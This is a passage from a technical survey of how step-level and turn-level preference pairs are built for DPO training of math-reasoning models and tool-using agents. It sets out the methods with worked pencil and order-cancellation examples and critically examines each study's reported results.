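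Better credit assignment is a doubtful explanation for them. The final outcome still determines which turn in each match is preferred, so a good turn in a failed attempt is treated as rejected. If every turn has exactly one match, the new loss initially updates the model in the same direction as trajectory-level DPO, but with a smaller weight. The directions differ later, as some matched pairs develop larger margins than others. But if the $\beta$ of 0.001 that Truong and colleagues report is the one in this formula, the log-ratios of two matched turns would have to differ by 1,000 before the weight on that pair fell from 0.5 to 0.27. All pairs would therefore have nearly equal weight for most of training, even with the factor $(1-p)^2$.

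The gains may instead come from leaving out turns that have no match, or from dividing by the number of matches so that long attempts don't dominate. The experiments don't separate these effects. They also don't test the ten-turn case directly, because the agent could take at most three turns in training, compared with up to ten in the tests.

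## Building pairs from single steps of a mathematical solution

Comparing single steps avoids penalising the good parts of a failed solution. Both members of a step-level pair share the same problem and earlier correct steps, and differ only in the next step. Written solutions do not involve the random replies that complicate agent training. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a general shift from comparing whole solutions towards comparing steps.

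Write a solution as a series of steps $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and let $k$ be the step at which the pair differs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(c^w_k) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(c^l_k)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_\theta(c_k) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})}.$$

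This is the single-response DPO loss with the correct steps treated as part of the prompt. Agents whose actions change an environment can learn from the same kind of pair, but they have more difficulty returning to an earlier point.

### A pair from a four-step solution

Suppose a school orders 6 boxes of 15 pencils, finds that a third of the pencils are broken, and shares the good ones equally among 4 classes. Asked how many pencils each class gets, a model writes:

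1. 6 × 15 = 90, so the school has 90 pencils.
2. A third of 90 is 30.
3. So there are 30 good pencils.
4. 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5, so each class gets 7.5 pencils.

Step 3 is wrong, because 30 is the number of broken pencils. A program can find this out without reading the solution. It lets the model finish the problem eight times from the end of step 2 and eight times from the end of step 3. From step 2, seven completions reach the right answer, 15. From step 3 only one does, perhaps because the model notices that nobody can hand out half a pencil and goes back. The success rate falls from 0.875 to 0.125, which points to step 3. One of the seven successful completions then supplies a better third step:

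| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Shared context | The problem, step 1 and step 2 |
| Preferred step | 90 − 30 = 60, so there are 60 good pencils. |
| Rejected step | So there are 30 good pencils. |

Eight completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate. At 95% confidence, seven successes in eight are compatible with a true rate from 47% to nearly 100%, and one in eight with a rate from almost zero to 53%. The drop is still fairly clear, because a difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time if the step had no effect (Fisher's exact test).

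Smaller drops are much less reliable evidence of a bad step. Suppose the model succeeds 75% of the time both before and after a harmless step. If it makes eight attempts from each point, the second set will have fewer successes than the first in 39% of cases, and at least four fewer in 2%. Marking every step followed by a drop as bad will therefore mislabel many sound ones.

### A stronger model looks for the first error

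*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 or a person, instead of counts, to find the first wrong step in a solution. The researchers prompted the model to number its steps and collected the solutions with wrong final answers. The first wrong step in each became the rejected step. The model then wrote several new continuations from the steps before it. The researchers kept those that reached the right answer and took the first new step as the preferred one.

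A right answer can follow a wrong step, so they also filtered out faulty preferred steps. This problem is small in the pencil example. If the counts reflect the true rates and every completion from a correct third step succeeds, the model writes the wrong third step about 14% of the time, and only 2% of its right answers contain that step.

One published pair comes from a problem that reduces to finding the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The preferred step divides by 12 and correctly finds a remainder of 3. Adding a multiple of 12 was a sound method, since 15 also leaves a remainder of 3, and the only error was in the arithmetic. But the pair trains the model to prefer division as well as correct arithmetic, because even two single steps can differ in more than one way.

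Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 pairs and trained models of several sizes, with these results in percent:

| Model | GSM8K, SFT | GSM8K, Step-DPO | MATH, SFT | MATH, Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 88.2 | 88.5 | 54.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 90.0 | 90.9 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.2 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 92.9 | 93.9 | 61.7 | 64.7 |

The gains on MATH grow with model size. With 5,000 pairs each, ordinary DPO scored 55.0 on MATH and Step-DPO scored 55.8 using the 7-billion-parameter model. Using the 72-billion-parameter model, they scored 62.5 and 64.1. A MATH score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so only the difference with the larger model is much evidence for Step-DPO.

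The main cost is the reader. It has to recognise the errors of the model in training, which becomes harder as that model improves.

### Errors sampled from a correct solution

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, worked in the opposite direction and needed no reader. They cut a correct solution after a random step and had the model continue from there until it produced a wrong answer. In each pair, the original continuation is preferred to the new one. The loss covers only the steps after the cut, but it doesn't identify which of them contains the mistake.

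A competent model rarely makes mistakes when it continues from correct steps, so Lu and colleagues made errors more likely by raising the sampling temperature. They started at 1.1 and increased it by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because a sudden jump to a high temperature produced garbled text. A token that is 100 times less probable than the most likely one at temperature 1 is only 27 times less probable at 1.4.

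The method assumes that a solution with the right answer has correct steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 such solutions and found errors in 2 of the 369 steps. They had already removed solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies", which suggest a failed program or a change of approach.

They tried the method on both plain-text solutions and solutions that alternate between text and code. They mixed the new pairs with ordinary ones and compared the result with DPO on about the same total number of pairs. Each cell gives the GSM8K score, then the MATH score.

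| Starting model | SFT | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained on text with code | 76.8 / 43.2 | 79.0 / 45.7 | 80.1 / 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B, text only | 77.7 / 28.2 | 81.4 / 29.0 | 81.7 / 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.1 / 39.3 | 78.3 / 41.1 | 80.4 / 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 86.4 / 55.8 | 88.2 / 57.5 | 88.5 / 58.1 |

Step-controlled pairs gave better results in all eight comparisons, though the text-only gain is just 0.3 points on each test. For MathCoder, comparing against the equal-data baseline overstates the benefit, because ordinary DPO scored higher, at 79.2 and 42.9, when trained on fewer pairs. Lu and colleagues report that the method is not very effective for solutions written purely in code.

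They also looked at which tokens get low implicit rewards from the trained models. One faulty solution computes "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4). The step-controlled model's implicit rewards single out this wrong expression, while the DPO model's do not. They show only a few such cases.

### Scoring steps by their continuations

The eight-completion test in the pencil example is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates an exact probability by counting successes among random samples. It identifies a step from which this particular model seldom recovers, which may not be the first mathematically wrong step that a reader would find. The count can fall a great deal after a valid but awkward choice of method, and it hardly falls after a slip that the model usually corrects.

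In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) argue for training on the steps from which the model does not recover. They look for the "first pit" in a failed solution, the first step after which the model's continuations can be expected to fail. They cut the solution off just after the pit and use it as the rejected output. The preferred output is a complete correct solution written by a stronger model. The two outputs may begin with different steps, so training can still lower the probability of sound steps before the pit.

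Setlur and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on growing numbers of synthetic problems from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ordinary DPO largely stopped improving as they added problems. The version with pits kept improving, and did about as well as SFT did with eight times as much data.

They explain this result by showing that DPO on single steps is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage, the value of taking the step minus the value of the state before it. *GPO* (2025), which concentrates training on critical steps, states a similar theorem. If both steps come from the reference model and the preferences follow their advantages $A$, the best policy is

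$$\pi^*(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})\; e^{A(c_k)/\beta}.$$

The wrong step in the pencil example has an advantage of 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.75. With $\beta = 0.4$, which Lai and colleagues used for most models, the step's probability before rescaling is about 0.15 times its former value. If a program always picks the step with the higher count, training pushes the margin beyond this optimum, as it does with an answer checker.

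In the experiments reported in *GPO*, its version of DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on all seven tests, by 1 to 7 points.

The estimates are expensive. Scoring every step of 32 six-step solutions with eight completions each takes 1,536 completions for a single problem.

### Sibling steps in a search tree

Tree search spends its completions more selectively. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, grow a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each branch a possible next step. The search starts at the problem and walks down the tree, at each node choosing the step $c$ with the highest value of

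$$Q(s,c) + \kappa\, p(c \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s')},$$

where $s'$ is the partial solution after the step, $N$ counts earlier visits, $p$ is the model's probability for the step with a penalty on length, and $\kappa$ sets how much to explore. The formula favours steps that have done well so far and plausible steps that the search has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree the model writes new steps and continues to an answer, and the result updates the $Q$ values on the way back up.

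Xie and colleagues score a partial solution by adding its outcome (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an unfinished solution) to the model's own confidence that the work so far is correct. At each depth of the search tree, they pair the steps with the highest and lowest $Q$ from the same parent, so a tree ten steps deep gives ten pairs.

At an easy point in the problem all the siblings may be correct, and the pair then records little but noise. Xie and colleagues therefore use the visit counts $N_w$ and $N_l$ of the two steps to soften each label. With $m$ for the margin inside $\sigma$, the loss on a pair is

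$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}.$$

This loss is lowest at $m = \log(N_w/N_l)$. If the search visited the preferred step six times and the rejected one twice, the target margin is log 3 ≈ 1.1. The softened label thus keeps the margin from growing without limit. If the rejected step has more visits than the preferred one, the target becomes negative and training favors the rejected step.

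The method raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 75.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 34.7% on MATH. The starting model did so poorly on MATH that Xie and colleagues added reference steps to the training data, and part of the MATH gain may come from these outside solutions.

*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* also labels steps by tree search. *CPL* (2024) argues for search over Step-DPO on the grounds that finding the first error may yield more accurate preferences but explores too few lines of reasoning. Its loss adds the search's advantage estimates to each pair, because some pairs of steps differ far more in value than others.

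### Weighting every step of a solution

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO throws away every step except one. They pair whole solutions and give each step its own weight. A process reward model, a separate network trained to judge partial solutions, scores each step between 0 and 1. The weight of step $i$ with score $r_i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{ in a preferred solution}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{ in a rejected one}.$$

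Training then raises the good steps of a right solution most strongly and lowers the bad steps of a wrong one most strongly.

The effect is mild because Xu, Mao and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$, so no step can have more than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the weight of another in the same solution. If the four steps of the pencil solution scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their weights would be 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30. Training would still lower the probability of the two correct steps, about two-thirds as strongly as that of the wrong step.

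The weights also add up to 1 in every solution, so each step of an $n$-step solution has a weight of $1/n$ as $\gamma$ approaches zero. Xu, Mao and colleagues write that the method becomes ordinary DPO in this limit, but ordinary DPO gives each step a weight of 1. The method therefore corrects for length too, which may account for some of its advantage.

To limit the computation needed to train the reward model, they sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step with the final result of its solution. A sound step in a failed solution gets a 0, but similar steps occur in many solutions, so the network learns roughly how often they lead to a correct answer. Labeling took 8.5 hours of GPU time. Adding real continuations from each step took far more computation and changed the final system's accuracy by only about a point.

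The table gives GSM8K and MATH scores for four fine-tuned models.

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 / 28.2 | 70.7 / 24.8 | 79.6 / 28.9 | 81.4 / 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5 / 32.6 | 62.3 / 23.4 | 80.1 / 31.8 | 82.0 / 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 86.4 / 51.7 | 87.3 / 51.7 | 86.6 / 52.9 | 87.9 / 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 88.3 / 53.9 | 27.3 / 20.0 | 88.4 / 54.9 | 89.3 / 55.4 |

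Full-Step-DPO beats Step-DPO in every comparison, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. The DPO column is a poor baseline, however, because ordinary DPO made the Qwen2 model much worse here, while Lai and colleagues got a small gain from it on the same model. The drop must therefore come from the pairs or the training settings.

The table also provides an independent test of Step-DPO, and the results are discouraging. Step-DPO raised MATH scores by about a point, except for Llama 3, whose score fell slightly. On two sets of harder problems, it lowered the score in five of eight comparisons, although these sets are small. The Mistral and Llama models were trained on the pairs that Lai and colleagues published, in which the rejected steps are other models' mistakes.

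### Errors edited into correct steps

Another way to build pairs is to introduce errors into correct steps deliberately. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) take a model's correct solution and ask the same model to introduce an error into each step by replacing, swapping or deleting about ten tokens. The correct third step of the pencil solution might become "90 − 30 = 50, so there are 50 good pencils". The original step is preferred to the edited one, and nobody has to find the error because its position is already known.

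The kinds of error come from mistakes the models made in real solutions. Wrong arithmetic, wrong substitutions, dropped terms and similar slips made up about 75% of Qwen2-7B's mistakes. The two steps in a pair are nearly identical, which can make the probability of both fall during training, so Xu, Yu and colleagues add a loss term to counter this.

They train on the edited pairs together with ordinary pairs of whole solutions. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct the results were:

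| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| Whole-solution pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 |

Either kind of pair alone gives most of the gain, and adding the edited steps to ordinary pairs raises the MATH score by 1.7 points. For this model, scores fell when each problem contributed more than one edited pair. Sets of pairs dominated by one type of error also did worse than a random mixture.

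### Whose mistakes the model unlearns

These methods take their steps from different places:

| Method | Preferred step | Rejected step | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | New attempt by the model | The model's own mistake | GPT-4 or a person |
| Step-Controlled DPO | The model's correct solution | The model at a raised temperature | Final answer |
| First pit | A stronger model's solution | The model's own mistake | Sampled continuations |
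| Tree search | The model, sometimes a reference solution | The model | Search values |
| Full-Step-DPO | The model's correct solution | The model's own mistake | Final answer and learned reward |
| Error injection | The model's correct solution | An edit made on request | Known in advance |

The source of the rejected step matters because training can only remove mistakes that the model would otherwise make. On the assumptions above, the pencil model calls the 30 broken pencils good in about 14% of its attempts from step 2, and removing that mistake would prevent one failure in eight. If it wrote 90 − 30 = 50 only once in a thousand attempts, removing that error would prevent almost no failures, even though the loss on the pair would fall just as well.

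Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose the model gives a certain bad answer 30% of the time, but the source of the training pairs almost never produces it. Training can then reach a perfect loss on the pairs while the model still gives the bad answer 30% of the time.

The experiments support the principle only weakly. Error injection should suffer most from this problem, yet training on edited pairs alone worked as well as training on pairs of sampled solutions. The edits imitate the kinds of mistakes the model makes, and this may be enough if training makes the model's arithmetic more accurate in general. None of these studies tested the principle directly by comparing edited steps with sampled wrong steps on the same problems.

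Lai and colleagues similarly argue that the preferred step should come from the model being trained. Qwen2-7B scored 55.8 on MATH when it corrected its own wrong steps and 55.1 when GPT-4 corrected them. They attribute the difference to the low probability that Qwen2-7B gives to GPT-4's wording, which makes the step hard to learn. However, the difference is only about one standard error.

### Recent comparisons with Step-DPO

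GSM8K and MATH no longer separate strong models. GPT-4o solved 95.8% of GSM8K in 2024, and today's leading models solve nearly all of both sets. The scores in this section are useful only for comparing ways of training small models within a single study. Before any further training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scores 49.6 on MATH in Lai and colleagues' tables, 52.2 in Xu, Yu and colleagues' tables, and 54.2 in *MDPO* (Lin, 2025). This spread is larger than most of the gains discussed here.

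Lin's method combines three kinds of pair: whole solutions, continuations from an unreliable step, and corrected calculations. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the multi-turn M-DPO. To find an unreliable step, Lin samples continuations after each step and picks one after which the share of wrong answers rises. With few samples, this rule often wrongly picks out harmless steps. For the calculation pairs, GPT-4 finds the first arithmetic error.

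With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Step-DPO scored 82.1 on GSM8K and 55.1 on MATH, and Lin's combination scored 83.4 and 56.5. The combination also replaced the DPO loss with SimPO, which on its own scored 82.1 and 54.9, so the finer pairs probably explain most, but not necessarily all, of the difference. The calculation pairs did best on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, where they raised the score from 42.1 to 45.5 while Step-DPO reached 42.9. Lin had added problems with larger numbers to the training data for these pairs, which favours them on this test. An agent that can calculate with a Python interpreter would need these pairs less.

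Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, question whether pairs should be built from single steps, since a model can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose an unsuitable approach. They had the model attempt 450 problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each result, and a judge model scored every solution between 0 and 1. Their method, CU-DPO, first trains on pairs that rank the best strategy above each of the others, then on pairs that use the same strategy but differ in how well the model carried it out.

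They compared it with Step-DPO, using an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and three sets of harder problems, including proofs.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Both | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

The average gain is 2.1 points for Step-DPO, 6.0 for CU-DPO and 8.2 for both together. The paper reports 2.4, 5.0 and 7.1, which do not match its scores. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, as expected if step pairs repair the execution of a solution and strategy pairs improve the choice of approach. Each test has only 150 problems and a standard error of about four points, so the advantage of CU-DPO over Step-DPO is less certain than the consistent order suggests.

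## Building pairs from single turns of a tool-using agent

A turn-level pair uses the same loss as a step-level pair, but the shared history is harder to recreate when the agent uses tools. A reasoning step changes only the text, so deleting everything after an earlier step is enough to return to it. Deleting text doesn't undo changes that a tool call may have made to a database, a file or a web page.

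Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to cancel the lamp she ordered. The agent looks up her account and finds two open order numbers, but not what each order contains. The first is for a coffee machine and the second is for the lamp. In one attempt, the agent checks both orders and cancels the second. In another, it cancels the first without checking. The divergence point is the turn after the account lookup. Testing whether checking the orders would have prevented the mistake requires rerunning the agent from that turn with both orders still open. If the first order is already cancelled in the database, the task is different and easier because only the lamp order remains open.

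Let $e$ stand for everything outside the text, here the shop's database and the customer's wishes. Let $Q(s,e,a)$ be the chance of success if the agent writes turn $a$ after history $s$ and then continues as usual. (This is the $Q$ of the M-DPO derivation without the penalty.) The label on a pair is correct if

$$Q(s,e,a^w) > Q(s,e,a^l),$$

with the same $s$ and the same $e$ on both sides. A single success or failure is only a noisy sign of $Q$, because it also depends on what the customer says next and on the agent's later mistakes.

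### Matching finished attempts

Pairs take the least work to build when they come from attempts that have already ended. A program looks for a successful and a failed attempt in which the agent reached the same situation and then acted differently. Tang (2026) used this method in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. The tasks came from tau2-bench, a benchmark of 375 customer-service tasks for airlines, shops, telecom companies and banks, in which the customer is simulated. The agent was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model guided by ToolGraph, a map of which tools tend to follow which in successful attempts. ToolGraph adds a plan to the agent's prompt and helps choose among up to three candidate turns.

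For a failed attempt, Tang's program records the customer or order, the facts known so far and the goal still open. It then searches the successful attempts at the same task for a turn with the same customer or order, the same goal and at least 40% overlap in known facts. The overlap is the number of facts known in both attempts divided by the number known in either. The program takes the history and the preferred turn from the best match, and the rejected turn from the failed attempt.

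A 40 per cent overlap is a loose standard for a match. Just before the wrong cancellation, the failed agent knows the account and the order numbers. Just before the right one, the successful agent also knows the contents of both orders and the payment method. They share two facts out of five, which is enough. The program could therefore build a pair from the history in which the agent has opened both orders, with cancelling the second order preferred and cancelling the first rejected. The label is correct, but an agent that has seen a coffee machine in the first order would be unlikely to cancel it. The pair doesn't correct the failed agent's actual mistake, which was cancelling an order before looking at what was in it.

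If matching finds no suitable turn, the program compares a success with the failure message by message, checking only who wrote each message and its first 50 characters. The pair is the agent's first turn in each attempt from the point where they differ. This would catch the premature cancellation, because both attempts are the same up to the account lookup. But when the first difference is in a customer message, the program skips to the agent's next turns, which may be replies to different remarks.

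A filter then checks the pairs against tau2-bench's annotations, which mark individual tool calls as correct or incorrect. It discards a pair if the successful attempt contains a wrong call before the divergence, or if the annotations mark the rejected call as correct. The filter removed 57% of the candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking. The retail figure shows that the first difference between a success and a failure is an unreliable guide to what caused the failure. In the printed algorithm, however, the filter applies only to message-by-message alignment, so it does not check pairs from the looser state matching.

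The whole procedure produced 161 pairs. These are the average rewards:

| | Airline | Retail | Banking | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ToolGraph | 0.600 | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.304 |
| ToolGraph | 0.667 | 0.289 | 0.058 | 0.338 |
| ToolGraph and DPO | 0.713 | 0.319 | 0.072 | 0.355 |

Telecom stayed between 0.465 and 0.480. Across airline and retail, DPO raised the average reward on 40 tasks and lowered it on 25. A split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if DPO made no difference.

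Even that overstates the evidence, because Tang tried 16 training configurations on the full benchmark and reports the one with the highest reward. The pairs also came from attempts at the test tasks, and the filter used those tasks' annotations. Tang therefore describes the result as improvement within the benchmark, and it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle new tasks.

In an earlier version, the training pairs omitted ToolGraph's plan, which the deployed agent had in its prompt. Training on these pairs lowered the reward from 0.349 to 0.296. Tang blames this mismatch, which is plausible because DPO changes the probability of a turn given a particular history, and the plan is part of that history. The later version changed the tool graph as well as the prompt, so no experiment isolates the effect of the prompt.

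Divergence-point pairs have a limit in telecom, where about half of the attempts used up their 50 steps before changing anything, mostly by looking up one phone line after another. Attempts that did act nearly always took the right action. Tang notes that the pairs give no direct signal for attempts that never act. The first difference between two attempts can come long before the moment when the failed one should have stopped looking and acted. Tang suggests using demonstrations of that moment instead.

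### Corrections and reflections

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also aligns finished attempts, but for agents that read screenshots and operate a computer with the mouse and keyboard. It compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same or an equivalent task and looks for the first turn where the actions differ while the two computers are still in functionally equivalent states. Each such turn can give two pairs.

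In the *correction pair*, the rejected turn is the mistake itself. On the shop's website, the rejected turn clicks "cancel" beside the first order, and the preferred turn opens the order. A vision-language model copies the preferred turn from the successful attempt. If no turn in that attempt fits, a general model writes a new preferred turn.

The *reflection pair* starts one turn later, when the screen shows that the coffee machine has been cancelled. In the rejected turn, the agent carries on as if nothing were wrong, perhaps telling the customer that the lamp is taken care of. Xue and colleagues synthesise the preferred turn, in which the agent notices the unexpected screen and plans a remedy. Because the pair's history comes from the failed attempt, the agent learns to recover from a situation it actually gets into.

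The labels are less reliable than those from a controlled comparison. Xue and colleagues don't describe running the copied or synthesised turns to see whether they lead to success. A plan to fix a mistake can read well and still fail, for instance if the shop cannot reinstate a cancelled order. Another model writes some of the preferred turns, so differences in phrasing can mislead training, as they can with expert pairs.

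On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, preference training raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned from its own successful attempts by 3.2 points, and that of a 72-billion-parameter one by 3.0 points. The smaller model solved 56.7% of the tasks after another round of both kinds of training. Xue and colleagues don't report results for correction and reflection pairs separately. They also found that success rates varied even when the model always chose its most probable output, because delays, network problems and small changes in how the screen was drawn could make the same actions lead to different states. The computer's state is therefore difficult to match between attempts, and outcomes can differ for reasons unrelated to the turn being compared.

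### Restoring the environment

If the environment can save its state, nobody needs to search for two similar situations. The program can return to one situation and try several turns from it. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, built simulated environments for this purpose, each with a database that can be reset and a program that verifies whether the agent completed the task. They first fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model on 30,395 verified demonstrations. Then they collected preference pairs as follows:

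1. The model attempts a task, always choosing its most probable output. The program saves the environment before each turn, up to ten times.
2. At each saved point, the model writes two alternative turns at a sampling temperature of 1.
3. The program restores the environment, executes one alternative and lets the model finish the task, again with its most probable output. It then does the same for the other alternative.
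4. The verifier labels each completed attempt as a success or a failure.
5. If a saved point has both a success and a failure, the two diverging turns become a pair. Each point gives at most one pair.

In the lamp example, the agent cancels the first order in the original attempt and fails. In one alternative, it asks the customer for the order number, but she doesn't know it, and the agent later guesses wrong. In the other, it opens the first order, finds the coffee machine, and goes on to cancel the right order. The pair therefore uses opening the order as the preferred turn and one of the two failed turns as the rejected turn. The continuations determine these labels, but the loss doesn't include them.

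A task needs at most 21 completed attempts, counting the original and two more at each of ten points. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,150 pairs. The turns they compare average about 70 tokens and follow shared histories of about 3,300 tokens.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues argue that differences in outcome reflect the decisions, since every alternative starts from the same state and every continuation follows the same rule. This is a much stronger causal claim than matching finished attempts allows. If the environment's replies are fixed, the changed turn did cause the different outcome, but it may have done so by accident. Even a harmless change in wording can lead the model to a different continuation in which it happens to make or avoid a later mistake. Always choosing the most probable output makes the continuation repeatable, but still gives only one sample of how the agent might continue.

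This matters most when the alternatives are equally good. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time after any of three turns, and treat the continuations as independent draws. The chance that the three outcomes include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - 0.6^3 - 0.4^3 = 0.72,$$

so 72% of such points would give a pair with a meaningless label. If one turn succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, a single continuation of each produces the wrong label in 30% of the pairs where the outcomes differ. Running several sampled continuations from each turn would reduce these errors, at a proportionally higher cost.

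Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested the model on three benchmarks that they kept out of training: the retail and telecom parts of tau2-bench, the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on tools from many different servers. The scores are in percent.

| Training | tau2-bench | BFCL v4, multi-turn | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
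| SFT | 85.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 88.2 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

The demonstrations account for most of the improvement. After DPO, the agent solved three more of the 89 tasks on MCP-Atlas and seven more of the 114 in the retail part of tau2-bench, while telecom stayed at 96.5%. On BFCL, most of the gain came from tasks in which the user leaves out a necessary detail, where the score rose from 47.0% to 55.0%. An agent that has learned to look or ask before acting should improve on these tasks. Each gain is small enough that chance may explain part of it, but scores rose on all three benchmarks with only 1,150 pairs.

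Song and colleagues also labelled each turn using a single continuation, but their WebShop scores collapsed. They always compared an expert's turn with the agent's, whereas the agent wrote both turns in the pairs used by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues. The two studies also differed in learning rates, environments and amounts of data. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues did not train on whole-trajectory pairs from the same environments, so it is unknown how much the single-turn pairs add.

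### Forcing both choices

Sampling may never produce a useful comparison. If the agent nearly always opens an order before cancelling it, two random alternatives will rarely show what happens when it doesn't. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies *skills*, ready-made procedures that an agent can load. For example, a retail skill for cancelling orders tells the agent to check the order's status, the cancellation window and whether the items qualify. The agent normally sees a short description of each skill and decides whether to load it. Instead of relying on sampling to produce both choices, the paper forces the agent to try each one.

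Skills often don't help. Chen and colleagues compared 513 pairs of runs, each pair on the same task with and without access to skills. Access turned failure into success in 13.5% of the pairs and success into failure in 8.4%, and made no clear difference in the rest. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. One BFCL case shows how a relevant skill can do harm. A user wanted to buy 100 shares at a limit price of \$150 and later cancel the order. Without the skill, the agent placed the order and cancelled it. With the skill for stock orders, it used the current price of \$227.16 instead of the user's limit and ran out of funds. It then picked an old order to cancel, which had already gone through.

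Chen and colleagues build pairs at points where the model is most uncertain about its next token. They sample continuations from the same history, with a temporary instruction that makes the model use the skill in some and skip it in others. A successful continuation is preferred to a failed one. If using and skipping the skill both succeed, the continuation with fewer steps is preferred, and if both fail, no pair is made. For training, they restore the original prompt and cover the first three agent turns after the fork. They also train on ordinary pairs of whole attempts.

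Preferring shorter attempts can reward a lucky guess. Suppose the agent opens both orders and always succeeds when it uses the cancellation skill, but guesses between them when it doesn't, and is right half the time. The pair favours the skill when the guess is wrong, but favours skipping it when the guess is right, because that attempt is shorter. Over many pairs these preferences balance out, so the agent learns no preference for a skill that would raise its success rate from 50% to 100%. Ranking choices by average success rate, and using length only to break ties, would avoid this problem.

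Chen and colleagues tested one round of training on ALFWorld with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. "Valid calls" is the percentage of skill calls that ran without an error.

| Training pairs | Tasks solved (%) | Skill calls per task | Valid calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 2.55 | 70.9 |
| Whole attempts only | 75.0 | 1.30 | 75.4 |
| Forks at uncertain points only | 70.3 | 1.77 | 81.0 |
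| Forks at skill calls only | 80.5 | 4.29 | 41.7 |
| Whole attempts and forks | 82.8 | 0.66 | 94.1 |

The percentages fit a test set of 128 tasks, which would put the best and second-best versions only three tasks apart. The agent's behaviour changed more clearly than its success rate. After training on both kinds of pair, it calls skills about a quarter as often as before, and almost every call works. Training only on pairs from forks at uncertain points did worse than no training, so here the turn-level pairs had to be combined with whole-attempt pairs. Choosing the forks at random, with whole-attempt pairs included, gave 80.5%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the uncertain points.

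### Branching from an expert's attempt

An expert's recorded attempt can supply both the history and a good next turn. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces IPR, a method that takes each turn of the expert's attempt, gives the agent the turns before it, and lets the agent finish the task. IPR then scores the expert's next turn and the agent's next turn by running the fine-tuned model five times from each and averaging the final rewards.

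In the lamp example, the expert has looked up the account and next opens an order, while the agent cancels one without checking it. If four of the five continuations succeed after the expert's turn and none succeed after the agent's, the scores are 0.8 and 0. IPR forms a pair if the agent's score is lower by more than a set threshold and the agent's attempt also ends with a lower reward than the expert's. The loss compares everything from that turn to the end of the two attempts, so it also penalizes good later turns in the agent's attempt. IPR adds this loss to a loss on whole attempts and an imitation loss.

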